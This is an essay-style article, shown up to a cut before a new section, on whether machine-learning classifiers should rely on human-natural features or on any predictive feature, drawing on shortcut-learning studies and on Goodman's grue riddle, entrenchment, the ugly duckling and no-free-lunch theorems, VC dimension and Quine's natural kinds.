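# Whether learning systems should rely on features natural to humans or on any features that predict

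## What the dispute is about

Computer programs that learn from examples base their answers on properties of those examples, and the property that works best may be one that no person would notice. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree over whether relying on such a property is a defect. One side wants learning systems to rely on features that people find natural, such as shape and colour, while the other accepts any feature that predicts the right answer. The question is older than the programs. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1906–1998) raised a version of it with his invented colour word "grue", which fits every emerald examined so far just as well as "green" does. The question returned in the late 2010s, when researchers found evidence that image-recognition programs use patterns people cannot see.

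### Cows and camels

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which a program learns to sort photographs into cows and camels. Most of the cow pictures show green pastures and most of the camel pictures show deserts, so the program learns only to answer "cow" for green landscapes and "camel" for beige ones. It does well on such pictures but gets a cow on a sandy beach wrong.

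Such a program is a classifier, a procedure that takes an input (here a photograph) and returns one of a fixed set of labels (here "cow" or "camel"). To build one, people collect photographs, label each one correctly, and split the collection at random into training data and a held-out test set. The program adjusts its internal settings until its answers mostly agree with the labels in the training data. The test set is not used in training, and the classifier's score is the share of test photographs it labels correctly.

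A feature is a property of the input, or a number computed from it, that the classifier uses to decide. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines the term broadly, as any function from inputs to real numbers. How "furry" an image is would count, and so would a weighted sum of ten thousand pixel values that people have no name for.

Now suppose the test set holds 1,000 photographs, half of cows and half of camels, and compare three rules. (The numbers are invented.)

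- One rule goes by the shape of the animal. It fails on 50 photographs in which the animal is half hidden or faces the camera.
- Another goes by the background, with grass for "cow" and sand for "camel". It fails on the 50 animals that happen to stand on the other kind of ground.
- The last goes by a pattern in the pixels. Most of the cow pictures came from a website that compresses its images in one way, and most of the camel pictures from a site that uses a different setting. Compression leaves a faint regular trace which people looking at the picture do not notice. This rule fails on the 50 photographs that came from the "wrong" site.

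Each rule is 95% accurate, and all three also tie on Ilyas and colleagues' measure of how useful a feature is. The label $y$ is $+1$ for a cow and $-1$ for a camel, and the feature $f(x)$ is $+1$ when it points to "cow" and $-1$ when it points to "camel". The feature's usefulness is the average of $y \cdot f(x)$ over the data, which is $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.90$ for all three. Nothing in these numbers would lead a training procedure that only reduces error to favor the animal over the grass or the compression trace.

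In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Three rules would have solved the task: shape, the number of white pixels, and position. The moons were smaller, and the stars always sat in the top right or bottom left, with the moons in the other two corners. The network learned position. It did very well on held-out pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing once the researchers broke the link between position and shape. They add that a convolutional network, which processes every part of the image in the same way, could not have taken this shortcut. Something other than the data therefore determined which rule the network learned. This is usually called inductive bias, meaning whatever leads a learner to one generalisation rather than another when both fit the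 examples.

There is also evidence that networks can use the compression trace to classify images. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) re-compressed the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into object categories, so that each category tended to have its own compression setting. The stronger they made this link, the better their networks scored on test images compressed in the matching way. When the link was strong, the networks did clearly worse on the original test images. The link in the original ImageNet is weak, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. The invented cow collection would reach 0.90, so that example exaggerates the problem. A real classifier is more likely to rely a little on the trace and mostly on other features than to rely on the trace alone.

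### Why the score does not settle it

Generalisation is success on cases that were not in the training data, whether they come from the same source as that data or from elsewhere. A held-out test measures only success on cases from the same source. People shuffle the collection before they split it, so the test photographs have the same mix of pastures, deserts and websites as the training photographs. A good score is therefore a guarantee about future cases from the same source, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, but not about cases from anywhere else. They also found that networks which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training could score equally on the held-out test and still behave differently on tests designed to probe them.

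A difference between the cases a system was trained on and those it later meets is a distribution shift. Two shifts pull the three rules apart:

| Rule | Held-out test set | Every cow on sand, every camel on grass | Usual landscapes, one compression setting for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal shape | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Background | 95% | 0% | 95% |
| Compression trace | 95% | 95% | 50% |

The middle column shows the obvious test. It exposes the background rule, but the compression rule gets a perfect score. To catch the compression rule, a tester has to suspect that compression matters, which is harder when its trace is invisible. This is a practical reason to care whether people can recognise a feature, apart from any philosophical one.

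*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) measured the effect of a real shift using images from camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes. The researchers trained a classifier on images from ten places in the American Southwest. It mislabelled 19.06% of images taken at the same places on other days, and 41.04% of images from nine new places with much the same species. When they cropped each image to a box around the animal, which left only some of the scenery, the error rate still more than doubled, from 8.14% at the familiar places to 19.56% at the new ones. Lighting, viewing angle and type of camera also vary from place to place, so the gap probably has several causes.

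The cow example comes from the same paper. It shows that a commercial labelling service returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence for an animal in an alpine pasture, but left "cow" out of its top five labels for two pictures of cows by the sea. The paper contains no other evidence about cows and none about camels. Later writers have sometimes reported the thought experiment about telling camels from cows as a finding. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), for example, credits Beery and colleagues with having trained a network to do this. Others have simulated the experiment. In *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021), the background matches the animal in 95%, 97% or 99% of cases, depending on the environment, and the numbers representing the animal are a hundredth the size of those representing the background, so the wrong feature is easier to learn.

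### Four properties that come apart

Much of the argument about features runs together four things that a feature can be.

A feature can be *predictive* in the data at hand, meaning that it correlates with the correct label there, as measured by a held-out test. It can be *recognisable* (or "human-natural"), meaning that people readily perceive or name it and treat it as a similarity between things. It can match a *natural kind*, a grouping that reflects how the world is organised, so that its members share many further properties. And it can be *projectible*, Goodman's word for a predicate whose observed instances support predictions about unobserved ones. In a 1947 letter quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman* (2014), Goodman wrote that he could usually tell whether a given predicate was projectible but could not define the term adequately.

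Some features of medical images are predictive even though humans don't recognise them. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) trained a network to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye, which retina specialists cannot readily do. It was right for 86.5% of photographs from the same collection as its training data. At a specialist eye hospital with a different camera and many more diseased eyes, it was right for 78.6%, where answering "female" every time would have scored about 54%. Whatever the network uses therefore generalises fairly well, although nobody can say with confidence what it is. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* reports a similar result for race, although experts know of no obvious sign of race in such images.

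Surgical ink is the opposite case. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied strongly on the marks doctors draw around lesions they already think are cancerous. Anyone can see the ink, and it predicts cancer very well in the archived images. But the marks are missing in a clinic where the network is supposed to help doctors decide which lesions look cancerous, so the ink is no help there. A feature can therefore be recognisable and predictive in one setting and still fail in another.

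A recognisable feature need not match a natural kind. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of round, green things, such as Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls. People can pick them out at a glance, but knowing that something belongs to the group tells them nothing more about it. Even where there is a natural kind, people may sort by something else. In experiments the encyclopedia describes, adults refused to call tea "water" but did call sewer water "water", even though they believed that tea was almost entirely H2O and that sewer water contained much less. Some philosophers suspect that there are more natural kinds than human categories can capture. If they are right, a feature with no name might correspond to one of those kinds.

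Finally, a feature can match a natural kind and still be useless for the task. Mammals are a clear example of a natural kind in biology, but being a mammal doesn't help distinguish cows from camels.

People who trust human features argue that the features we recognise tend to match real kinds, and that real kinds are projectible. People who trust prediction argue that features that predict well on the data will also predict well elsewhere. Both arguments rest on empirical claims that hold in some cases and fail in others. The round green things are a problem for the first argument, and the ink is a problem for the second.

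### Three views and three questions

Adversarial examples brought the two arguments into conflict. These are inputs that someone has altered so that a system gives a different output, although people see no relevant change. A system might label a photograph of a cow "camel" after someone has shifted its pixel values by amounts too small to see.

Ilyas and colleagues argued that in many cases the alteration acts on features that people cannot perceive but that do predict the label in ordinary photographs. If so, it is less clear whether the network is making a mistake or people are missing something, and three positions are open.

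- The *naturalist view* is that learning systems should rely on human-natural features, on the ground that evolution has fitted our sense of similarity to the world.
- The *predictive view* is that they may rely on any feature that predicts reliably, whether or not a person could recognise it.
- The *artefact view*, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner put forward in 2020, is that people must sort inscrutable predictive features into real patterns and by-products of the processing before they trust them.

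In the best-known statement of the predictive view, Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or ears are "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature". This describes what training rewards, but leaves open whether anyone should be content with that.

The disagreement is partly about values, such as how much accuracy is worth giving up for a system people can check. But much of it depends on three factual questions.

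One question in the dispute is whether inscrutable features lie in the data or in the network. The compression trace is in the file whether or not a network processes it, and Stojnić and colleagues could measure its link with the labels without training anything. Other patterns might arise only from the way a network transforms its input, as a lens flare arises in the camera and not in the scene. The predictive view is easiest to defend if the features are in the data. A pattern that arises in the network may still predict, but a user would want to know when it stops predicting.

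The dispute is also about which features still predict when the setting changes. Naturalists expect features natural to humans to do better. The evidence so far is mixed. Grass and ink are easy to see but fail in new settings, while the unknown signal in the retina mostly still predicts at a new hospital.

The remaining question is whether capable learners come to share human features without anyone making them. If they do, little is lost by following the naturalist's advice, and the dispute shrinks as systems improve. Otherwise, someone has to choose between human features and any features that predict. Convergence is still incomplete. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) identifies backgrounds as a particular source of error in CLIP and SigLIP 2, two widely used models that learn from images paired with text. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and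 colleagues, 2025) found that models of this type were the most sensitive of those compared to traces of how a picture was taken and processed.

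## Goodman's riddle and why data alone cannot choose the features

The three rules for sorting cows from camels all scored 95%, but a tester with the right photographs could have told the rules apart. Goodman's argument goes further, because for any set of observations, someone can define a rule that fits all of them and makes whatever prediction they like about the next case. More observations eliminate some of these rules but always leave others.

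### The old problem of induction and the new one

Goodman presented the argument in *The New Riddle of Induction*, a chapter of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Induction means drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher, had pointed out that a prediction neither reports an experience nor follows logically from one. He explained predictions by habit. People who have often seen smoke follow fire expect smoke when they see fire. Critics objected that Hume had described where predictions come from without showing that they are justified.

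Goodman thought the critics were asking for too much. People justify a deduction by showing that it conforms to the rules of logic, and they accept those rules because the rules permit the deductions they are willing to make. If a rule and an inference clash, people revise one or the other. Philosophers later called this method "reflective equilibrium", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Goodman held that induction, too, needs no justification beyond this, so the remaining task is to find rules that match the inductions people accept.

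Whether a positive instance confirms a generalisation depends on more than the logical form of the statements. The obvious rule is that every positive instance does, and the philosopher Carl Hempel had worked out a careful version of it based only on logical form. But if one piece of copper conducts electricity, that is evidence that other pieces do, whereas one man in a lecture room being a third son is no evidence that the other men there are, even though both generalisations have the form "all Fs are Gs". Goodman called a generalisation "lawlike" if its instances can confirm it and "accidental" if they cannot, and the new riddle is how to tell which is which.

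### Grue

Goodman invented "grue" to show that odd cases like the third sons are far too numerous to exclude by hand. A thing is grue if it is examined before some time *t* and is green, or if it is not examined before *t* and is blue.

Suppose that every emerald examined before *t* has been green. Each is also grue, a term that applies to things examined before *t* if they are green and to other things if they are blue. The emeralds are therefore positive instances of both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". If all emeralds are green, the next one examined after *t* will be green. If all emeralds are grue, it will be blue. Everyone knows to predict green, but under Hempel's rule the emeralds support both predictions equally. Goodman points out that, with a suitable choice of predicate, the same emeralds equally confirm any prediction about anything under this rule.

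No emerald changes colour in this story. A green stone that someone examined before *t* remains grue for good. A stone that nobody examines until later is grue only if it is blue, and it may have been blue in the ground for millions of years. Many retellings leave out the word "examined" and so turn the puzzle into one about stones that change colour on a certain date. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, does this on purpose, to keep things simple: his "grue" applies to whatever is green before the start of 2020 and to whatever is blue afterwards. A stone that stays grue in his sense has to turn blue at midnight. Quine (1969), in his essay *Natural Kinds*, keeps "examined". (Dorst's date has passed and emeralds are still green. That refutes his particular rule, but leaves every rule with a later date standing.)

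The wording affects which replies are available. One can object to the colour-change version that stones do not change colour without a cause, but this objection does not apply to Goodman's version. A reply by the philosopher Frank Jackson, which Dorst examines, works only if the definition mentions observation. Jackson says that if nobody had looked at the emeralds in the sample before *t*, they would still have been green but would not have been grue. They are grue only because of when people looked at them, so nobody should expect other emeralds to be grue as well. I think most readers will find this convincing at first. Dorst answers on Goodman's behalf that Jackson has to decide what would have happened if people had looked later, and to do so he must pick the imagined situation most similar to the real one. Someone who classed things by grue would judge similarity differently.

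Goodman's wording also fits machine learning better, because the examined cases correspond to the training data. A grue-like rule gives the right label on all of them and a different label everywhere else.

### Bleen, zirconium and emeroses

The definition of "grue" mentions a time and the definition of "green" apparently does not, so a natural repair is to ban predicates that refer to particular times or places. Goodman replies with a companion word, "bleen", which applies to blue things examined before *t* and to green things otherwise.

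| | Green things | Blue things |
|---|---|---|
| Examined before *t* | grue | bleen |
| Not examined before *t* | bleen | grue |

English speakers have to mention a time *t* to define "grue", but people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention *t* to define "green", as the word for things that are grue if examined before *t* and bleen otherwise. Let $c$ be 0 for green and 1 for blue, let $e$ be 0 for things examined before $t$ and 1 for the rest, and let $g$ be 0 for grue and 1 for bleen. Then $g = c + e$ and $c = g + e$, where $1 + 1$ counts as 0. The two equations have the same form, so logic alone cannot determine which pair of words is basic.

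Banning every generalisation that has an equivalent mentioning a place would not help either, because the ban would exclude every generalisation. For example, "all grass is green" is equivalent to "all grass in London or elsewhere is green".

Goodman takes more seriously the suggestion that background knowledge separates good generalisations from bad, but this moves the problem up to broader hypotheses. We know that samples of one material usually conduct electricity alike, and that men at a lecture usually differ in how many older brothers they have. Finding that all iron conducts electricity makes it more reasonable to generalise from a few pieces of zirconium, but does not support a generalisation about the objects on Goodman's desk. The broader hypothesis that each material is uniform in conductivity can explain this difference. But the same evidence about iron also fits the hypothesis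 that every class of things that are either all of one material or all on one desk is uniform in conductivity. To prefer the first hypothesis, one must already know which broad hypotheses are lawlike.

A footnote in the chapter shows that the problem also affects words for the things a generalisation is about. "Emerose" applies to emeralds examined before *t* and to roses examined later. All emeroses examined so far have been grue. If all emeroses are grue, roses examined after *t* will be blue. A learner can therefore be wrong about which cases belong together as well as about which property to predict. Grouping the cows of one website with the camels of another would be a mistake of this kind.

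### Entrenchment

In the last chapter of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Goodman distinguished "green" from "grue" by how people had used them rather than by their form or meaning. People *project* a generalisation when they adopt it after some of its instances have turned out true but while others remain unchecked. A predicate is *entrenched* to the extent that people have projected generalisations that use it. They have done this often with "green" and almost never with "grue".

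A predicate's record of use in past predictions belongs to the class of things it applies to rather than to the word itself. As Dorst stresses, all predicates that apply to exactly the same things are therefore equally entrenched. A new word for green things would be as entrenched as "green" on the day someone coined it. Entrenchment also differs from familiarity because people may often use a word without making predictions with it.

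In Dorst's summary, the rule works as follows.

1. Consider only generalisations that have some positive instances, no known counterexamples, and some cases still undecided.
2. Find those that conflict with each other.
3. In each conflict, prefer the generalisation whose predicate is much better entrenched in one position (subject or property), provided it does at least as well in the other position.

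"All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both pass the first step. They have the same subject, but "green" has a much longer record than "grue", so we choose the green generalisation. Entrenchment only breaks ties between generalisations that fit the evidence, so we reject even a well-entrenched one if it has a known counterexample.

If predicates could become entrenched only through their own past use, new ones would be at a disadvantage, so Goodman also let predicates inherit entrenchment. Suppose someone takes three red marbles from a newly filled bag. Nobody has ever made a prediction about "marbles in this bag", but people have made many about bagfuls, and the marbles in this bag are a bagful. Goodman called "bagful" a parent predicate because it applies to the class as a whole, and the new predicate inherits some entrenchment from it. If other bags have each turned out to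 hold marbles of a single colour, that further supports the prediction that the rest of this bag is red. Goodman called such broader generalisations about bags "overhypotheses".

### Is a history of use enough?

Howard Kahane, in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (1965), argued that the theory does not solve the riddle. He offered counterexamples to the whole theory and to particular parts of it. In a later exchange he focused on the second step above and doubted that anyone could clarify the necessary notion of conflict.

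The emerald example shows why this is difficult. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" are logically compatible, because both could be true if every emerald had been examined before *t*. They conflict only if we assume that some emeralds remain unexamined at *t*, and the evidence gathered so far does not include that fact. A defender can add the assumption in this case, but a general rule needs a general account of which assumptions to add.

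Goodman responded with a paper titled *On Kahane's Confusions* (1972). Creath's *A Query on Entrenchment* credits Goodman and his associates with an ingenious defence against repeated attacks, then raises a further obstacle. Even if the rules can be patched, one may doubt whether they should appeal to past use, since it is unclear why the words our ancestors happened to use should be a guide to emeralds.

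Dorst argues that philosophers have dismissed entrenchment too quickly, partly because most of them want it to explain why certain predictions are acceptable. Goodman, he says, meant it only to identify which predictions are acceptable, and thought that an accurate and informative way of doing so was all anyone could have. In Goodman's view, the predicates that became well entrenched through use "have thereby become the right ones"; people did not first discover that "green" was the right predicate and then start using it.

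Dorst also defends entrenchment by arguing that its rivals depend on it. The philosophers Barker and Achinstein had suggested that a single picture can represent the colour of all green things, while grue things need one picture in green paint and another in blue. Goodman replied that a painter could use black and white cross-hatching to stand for grue. This would be an unusual way to represent a colour, but anyone who objects to it for that reason is relying on custom. Dorst thinks the same reply works against many other proposals, because each singles out "green" only if people interpret its terms in the customary way.

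But then he turns the argument against Goodman. To know that "green" is better entrenched than "grue", we must know which things people meant the word "green" to include. Everything they have applied it to so far has also been grue, so the record of past usage is just more data that fits both classes.

Dorst compares this with a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. In the puzzle, someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. The function "quus" agrees with addition for such numbers and gives 5 otherwise. Nothing in the person's past answers shows whether they meant plus or quus. Goodman denied that innate tendencies could explain which classes people use, so Dorst thinks Goodman cannot reply that people naturally continue in the same way.

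Even the rule about entrenchment has a grue-like rival. Dorst imagines a rule under which well-entrenched generalisations are right to project until a certain date and wrong to project afterwards. The past success of entrenchment supports this rule as well as it supports the ordinary one. Goodman could appeal to the ordinary rule's longer record, but that would assume the rule he was trying to support.

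I find this objection strong against Goodman but much weaker against anyone who accepts that people share ways of sorting things. On that view, these shared tendencies determine which features people generalize from, and the record of usage is evidence of the tendencies. Quine held this view and explained the tendencies by natural selection.

### A machine with no linguistic past

A network that starts training from random settings has no record of past predictions, so none of its features is more entrenched than any other. Goodman's tiebreaker therefore gives no reason to prefer the shape of a cow over a compression trace unless someone supplies a record from elsewhere.

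The most obvious source is human language. The labels already come from there, since "cow" and "camel" are old words with a long record of successful use. But the network's working rule is something like "whatever has feature F is a cow", and an entrenched label doesn't determine what F should be. Requiring F to be entrenched too would count against a weighted sum of pixels with no counterpart in human language, but not against grass, which people have long made predictions about. This requirement would therefore have prevented the compression error but not the background error.

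Developers could instead let a system build its own record by favouring features it has used on earlier tasks. This resembles what Dorst calls personal entrenchment, the history of one individual's use. But the earliest choices would carry over to everything later. If a network's first task happened to reward using backgrounds, backgrounds would become its entrenched features. Goodman accepted something similar for people, whose categories he attributed to "chance choices sanctified by habit", but a developer who can change the first task has less reason to accept it.

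Goodman's overhypotheses are easier to transfer to machines than his tally of past uses. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, built a statistical learner that does roughly what the marble example requires. After it has seen several bags that each hold a single colour, it draws a strong conclusion about a new bag from one marble. But as in the zirconium problem, its designers still had to specify that bags are the unit to compare and colour is the property to track.

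A language model is a special case because it learns from text in which people regularly use "green" to make predictions and use "grue" mostly to discuss Goodman. The text therefore gives it a record of which words people have used for prediction. But that record covers only words, and many features inside a network correspond to no word.

A classifier that receives only the pixels of a photograph cannot compute "examined before *t*", so it cannot learn "grue" as Goodman defined it. The designer, not the data, ruled the predicate out by omitting the date from the input. But the exclusion is incomplete, because cameras and file formats change over the years and leave traces in the image that can stand in for the date.

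### The ugly duckling theorem

In *Knowing and Guessing* (1969), the physicist Satosi Watanabe showed that predicting new cases from the most similar old ones, without appealing to a history of use, still requires counting some features as more important than others. His result is known as the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because it implies that if all features count equally, an ugly duckling and an ordinary duckling are as similar as two ordinary ducklings.

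Suppose we have four photographs, showing a cow on grass, a cow on sand, a camel on sand and a camel on grass. A predicate either applies or does not apply to each photograph, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible predicates, if we count predicates that apply to the same photographs as one. One applies to none of the photographs, four apply to exactly one, six to two, four to three, and one to all four.

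We can measure the similarity of two photographs by counting the predicates on which they agree, meaning those that apply to both or to neither. A predicate that applies to both cows can include or exclude each of the two camels, which gives $2 \times 2 = 4$ predicates. Another 4 apply to neither cow, so the two cows agree on 8 of the 16. This count doesn't depend on their being cows, so every other pair also agrees on 8, including the cow on grass and the camel on sand. With $n$ objects there are $2^n$ predicates, and every pair agrees on exactly half.

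Given four photographs, of a cow on grass, a cow on sand, a camel on grass and a camel on sand, six predicates each apply to exactly two. Four of these are "cow", "camel", "on grass" and "on sand". The other two are less familiar, with one applying to the cow on grass and the camel on sand, and the other to the cow on sand and the camel on grass. They combine animal and ground in the same way that "grue" and "bleen" combine colour and time of examination.

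To make the two cows more similar than a cow and a camel, we have to give some predicates more weight, and our choice of weights determines which animals are most similar. Suppose "cow" and "camel" count three times each and the other 14 predicates count once. The two cows agree on both weighted predicates and six others, so they score $3 + 3 + 6 = 12$. A cow and a camel still score 8, whatever they are standing on. If we instead give the extra weight to "on grass" and "on sand", the cow on grass and the camel on grass score 12 and the two cows score 8.

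In practice, nobody counts all 16 predicates. If we count only animal and ground, the two cows agree on one of the two, while the cow on grass and the camel on sand agree on neither. But this gives the other predicates a weight of zero. Watanabe's theorem shows that a count of shared properties gives no ranking until someone has chosen which properties matter, not that similarity is an illusion.

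### No free lunch

In *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, David Wolpert (1996) proved similar results for prediction, now known as the "no free lunch" theorems. A small example shows the main idea.

Three yes-or-no features, written as 1 or 0, describe each photograph: whether the animal is cow-shaped, whether it stands on grass, and whether the file has the compression trace of the cow website. The training data cover five of the eight possible inputs: 000, 001 and 010 are camels, and 110 and 111 are cows. The inputs 011, 100 and 101 have not come up yet.

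Many rules fit these five examples perfectly. Here are three of them.

- The *shape* rule answers "cow" whenever the first digit is 1.
- The *vote* rule answers "cow" whenever at least two of the three digits are 1.
- The *grue-like* rule follows shape on the five inputs in the training data and answers the opposite on everything else.

For the unseen inputs 011, 100 and 101, in that order, shape predicts camel, cow, cow; vote predicts cow, camel, cow; and the grue-like rule predicts cow, camel, camel. Each unseen input could be a cow or a camel, so there are $2^3 = 8$ ways to complete the labels. For each completion, the table gives the number of correct predictions out of three for each rule.

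| True labels of 011, 100, 101 | Shape | Vote | Grue-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| camel, camel, camel | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| camel, camel, cow | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| camel, cow, camel | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| camel, cow, cow | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| cow, camel, camel | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| cow, camel, cow | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| cow, cow, camel | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| cow, cow, cow | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total out of 24 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Every rule scores 50% on average on unseen inputs, because half of the completions agree with its prediction for each input and half disagree. Getting the five training examples right therefore gives a rule no advantage.

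The average is 50% because it counts all eight completions equally, including those in which a cow-shaped animal turns out to be a camel. If all completions were equally likely, the labels of the seen inputs would carry no information about the others. That is a strong assumption about the world, and hardly anyone believes it, so the calculation does not prove that learning is impossible. It does show that the five examples alone cannot justify a different weighting.

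Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, explain how such results can be true when learning theory also proves that some methods are better than others. The theorems treat learning methods as taking only data as input. Any such method must have a built-in preference, which needs a justification that the data cannot give. But Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard methods also take a *model*, a set of candidate rules that the user supplies. One can then ask how well a method does given the model.

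Suppose the user supplies a model of three rules for the eight inputs: go by shape, go by ground, or go by trace. On the five training examples, they get 5, 4 and 3 right, respectively. A method that picks the best-fitting rule chooses shape, and one that picks the worst-fitting rule chooses trace. Learning theory gives good reasons to prefer the first method, because with enough examples of the same kind as the later cases, it will do nearly as well as the best rule in the model. But if none of the three rules is any good, the rule it picks won't be either. The bias comes from the user's choice of model, which the guarantee does not cover.

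### Does learning theory dissolve the riddle?

In *Reliable Reasoning* (2007), the philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni treat induction as a question about which methods are reliable, and try to answer it with statistical learning theory, the mathematics of learning from random samples. This suggests a way to dissolve Goodman's riddle. Perhaps a learner need not decide between "green" and "grue" in advance, but could use the sample to choose from a suitably limited family of rules.

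The usual measure of such a limit is the VC dimension, named after the mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A family of rules *shatters* a set of cases if, for every way of labelling them, some rule in the family produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the family can shatter. The family of all possible rules for the eight inputs above has VC dimension 8, because it can produce any labelling of all eight, so the fact that it fits the observed labels is no evidence in its favour.

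If a family of rules has a finite VC dimension $d$, a sample of the order of $(d + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ cases is enough to ensure, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, that the rule that best fits the sample has an error rate within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest in the family. This holds whatever process generates the cases, provided that the sample and the later cases come independently from the same process.

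Gruesome rules are easy to learn in this sense. One family of them contains, for every possible time *t*, the rule "emeralds first examined before *t* are green, and those examined later are blue". It also includes "all emeralds are green", the rule whose *t* never arrives. The family can give a single emerald either colour, by putting *t* after or before the day someone examined it. But if one emerald was examined on Monday and another on Tuesday, no rule in the family makes Monday's blue and Tuesday's green. The family can shatter one case but never two, so its VC dimension is 1.

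Suppose emeralds are green if first examined before day 60 and blue otherwise. A learner sees 100 emeralds, each first examined at a random moment in a period of 100 days, and places the switch somewhere between the last green stone and the first blue one. The chance that no stone is examined in the five days before day 60 is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, and the chance is the same for the five days after. The learner therefore has an almost 99% chance of placing the switch within five days of the right date.

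Now suppose all 100 emeralds come from the first 50 days and are all green. A switch on day 51, a switch on day 60 and no switch fit equally well, and 10,000 more emeralds from the same 50 days would not change that. The guarantee still holds, but only for further emeralds from those 50 days. If the learner prefers "always green", it will be wrong about every stone from day 60 onwards.

Goodman's riddle is about this second situation. Goodman put *t* after all the examined cases, so the learner has no sample that reaches past *t*. Once *t* has passed, examining new emeralds settles the question for that *t*, but the same problem arises for rules with a later date. Learning theory avoids the riddle by assuming that later cases come from the same source as the sample. This answers the riddle where the assumption is true, but someone who makes it about emeralds has already decided that the date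 of examination makes no difference.

The VC dimension cannot guide that decision, because it is the same whether rules are stated in terms of green or grue. Any family of colour rules can be restated with the translation $g = c + e$, which turns every prediction of "green" or "blue" into one of "grue" or "bleen". The translation is reversible, so the new family can shatter exactly the same sets of cases as the old one and has the same VC dimension. This is the same symmetry between "green" and "grue" that defeated the ban on predicates mentioning a time.

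### Every learner has a bias

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell concluded in a 1980 report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, that any learner with no inductive bias could repeat what it had seen but could not predict anything new, because it would have to keep every rule that fits the data. For each of the three unseen inputs in the example above, half of those rules answer "cow" and half answer "camel".

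The bias is harder to find in a modern network than in a list of candidate rules. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) gave the pictures in a standard training set random labels and found that ordinary image networks could still learn them all. Random labels have no pattern to generalise from, so the networks must have memorised them. The same kinds of network do generalise when the labels are correct. The range of rules a network can represent therefore cannot explain its success, since it includes a rule for almost any labelling. The explanation has to include which of these rules training tends to reach, given the network's structure, the selection and order of examples, and the procedure that adjusts the network's settings.

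A supporter of the predictive view cannot recommend choosing features from the data alone, because different features can fit the data equally well, and the learner's bias then determines which one it uses. If a network relies on a compression trace, its designers partly chose that outcome, even if nobody intended it. A naturalist, in turn, cannot complain that networks are biased while people just see what is there. A person who ignores the compression trace and looks at the animal is also biased, and the naturalist has to defend that bias by showing that human biases suit the world the system will work in.

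## The case for features natural to humans

The naturalist's defence of human biases starts with *Natural Kinds*, the essay in which the American philosopher W. V. Quine (1908–2000) took up Goodman's riddle. Other philosophers have since proposed reasons why the world contains kinds that minds could fit. Engineers usually argue, more practically, that people can check a system whose features they recognise.

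### Quine's argument

Quine starts with Hempel's raven puzzle. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", and a green leaf is a positive instance of the second statement. If positive instances confirm a generalisation, the leaf is evidence about the colour of ravens. Quine connects this puzzle to grue. Both are resolved if only some predicates are projectible and the negation of a projectible predicate need not be projectible. "Raven" and "black" are projectible, but their negations are not, so the leaf confirms neither statement.

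On this account, a projectible predicate is true of all and only the things of some kind. Ravens are a kind, but non-ravens, which include leaves and teapots, are not. Kinds depend on similarity. Quine, as quoted by Scholz (2024) in *Conceptual Spaces*, points out that a pair of green emeralds resemble each other more closely than a green emerald and a blue one do, even when both stones in the second pair count as grue.

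An appeal to kinds or similarity helps only if someone can explain one without assuming the other. Defining similarity by the number of kinds two things share requires knowing which sets are kinds. If every set counts, all pairs are equally similar, as in the ugly duckling theorem. Defining a kind as a set whose members all resemble each other more than they resemble anything outside it would exclude red things, because a red ball resembles an orange ball more than it resembles a red fire engine. Quine found no definition that worked and called similarity "logically repugnant".

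Quine thought that no creature could learn without an innate sense of similarity. Suppose an animal gets a reward for responding to a red circle. It will then respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle, although the reward taught it nothing about ellipses or triangles. Some "prior spacing of qualities", in Quine's phrase, must already place the ellipse nearer to the circle. Without it, all new stimuli would seem equally similar to the circle, and the animal could never form a habit. Experience can later change this initial spacing, which machine learning researchers would call an inductive bias.

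An innate spacing would explain why people make similar predictions, but not why those predictions tend to be right. Quine looked to Darwin to explain that. If creatures inherit their sense of similarity, those that it misleads have, he wrote, "a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind". An ape that sorted berries by the direction they faced would eat more poisonous ones than an ape that sorted them by colour. After many generations, the survivors' sense of similarity would fit the regularities that had mattered to their ancestors. Quine considered this explanation plausible but partial.

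### Using science to defend induction

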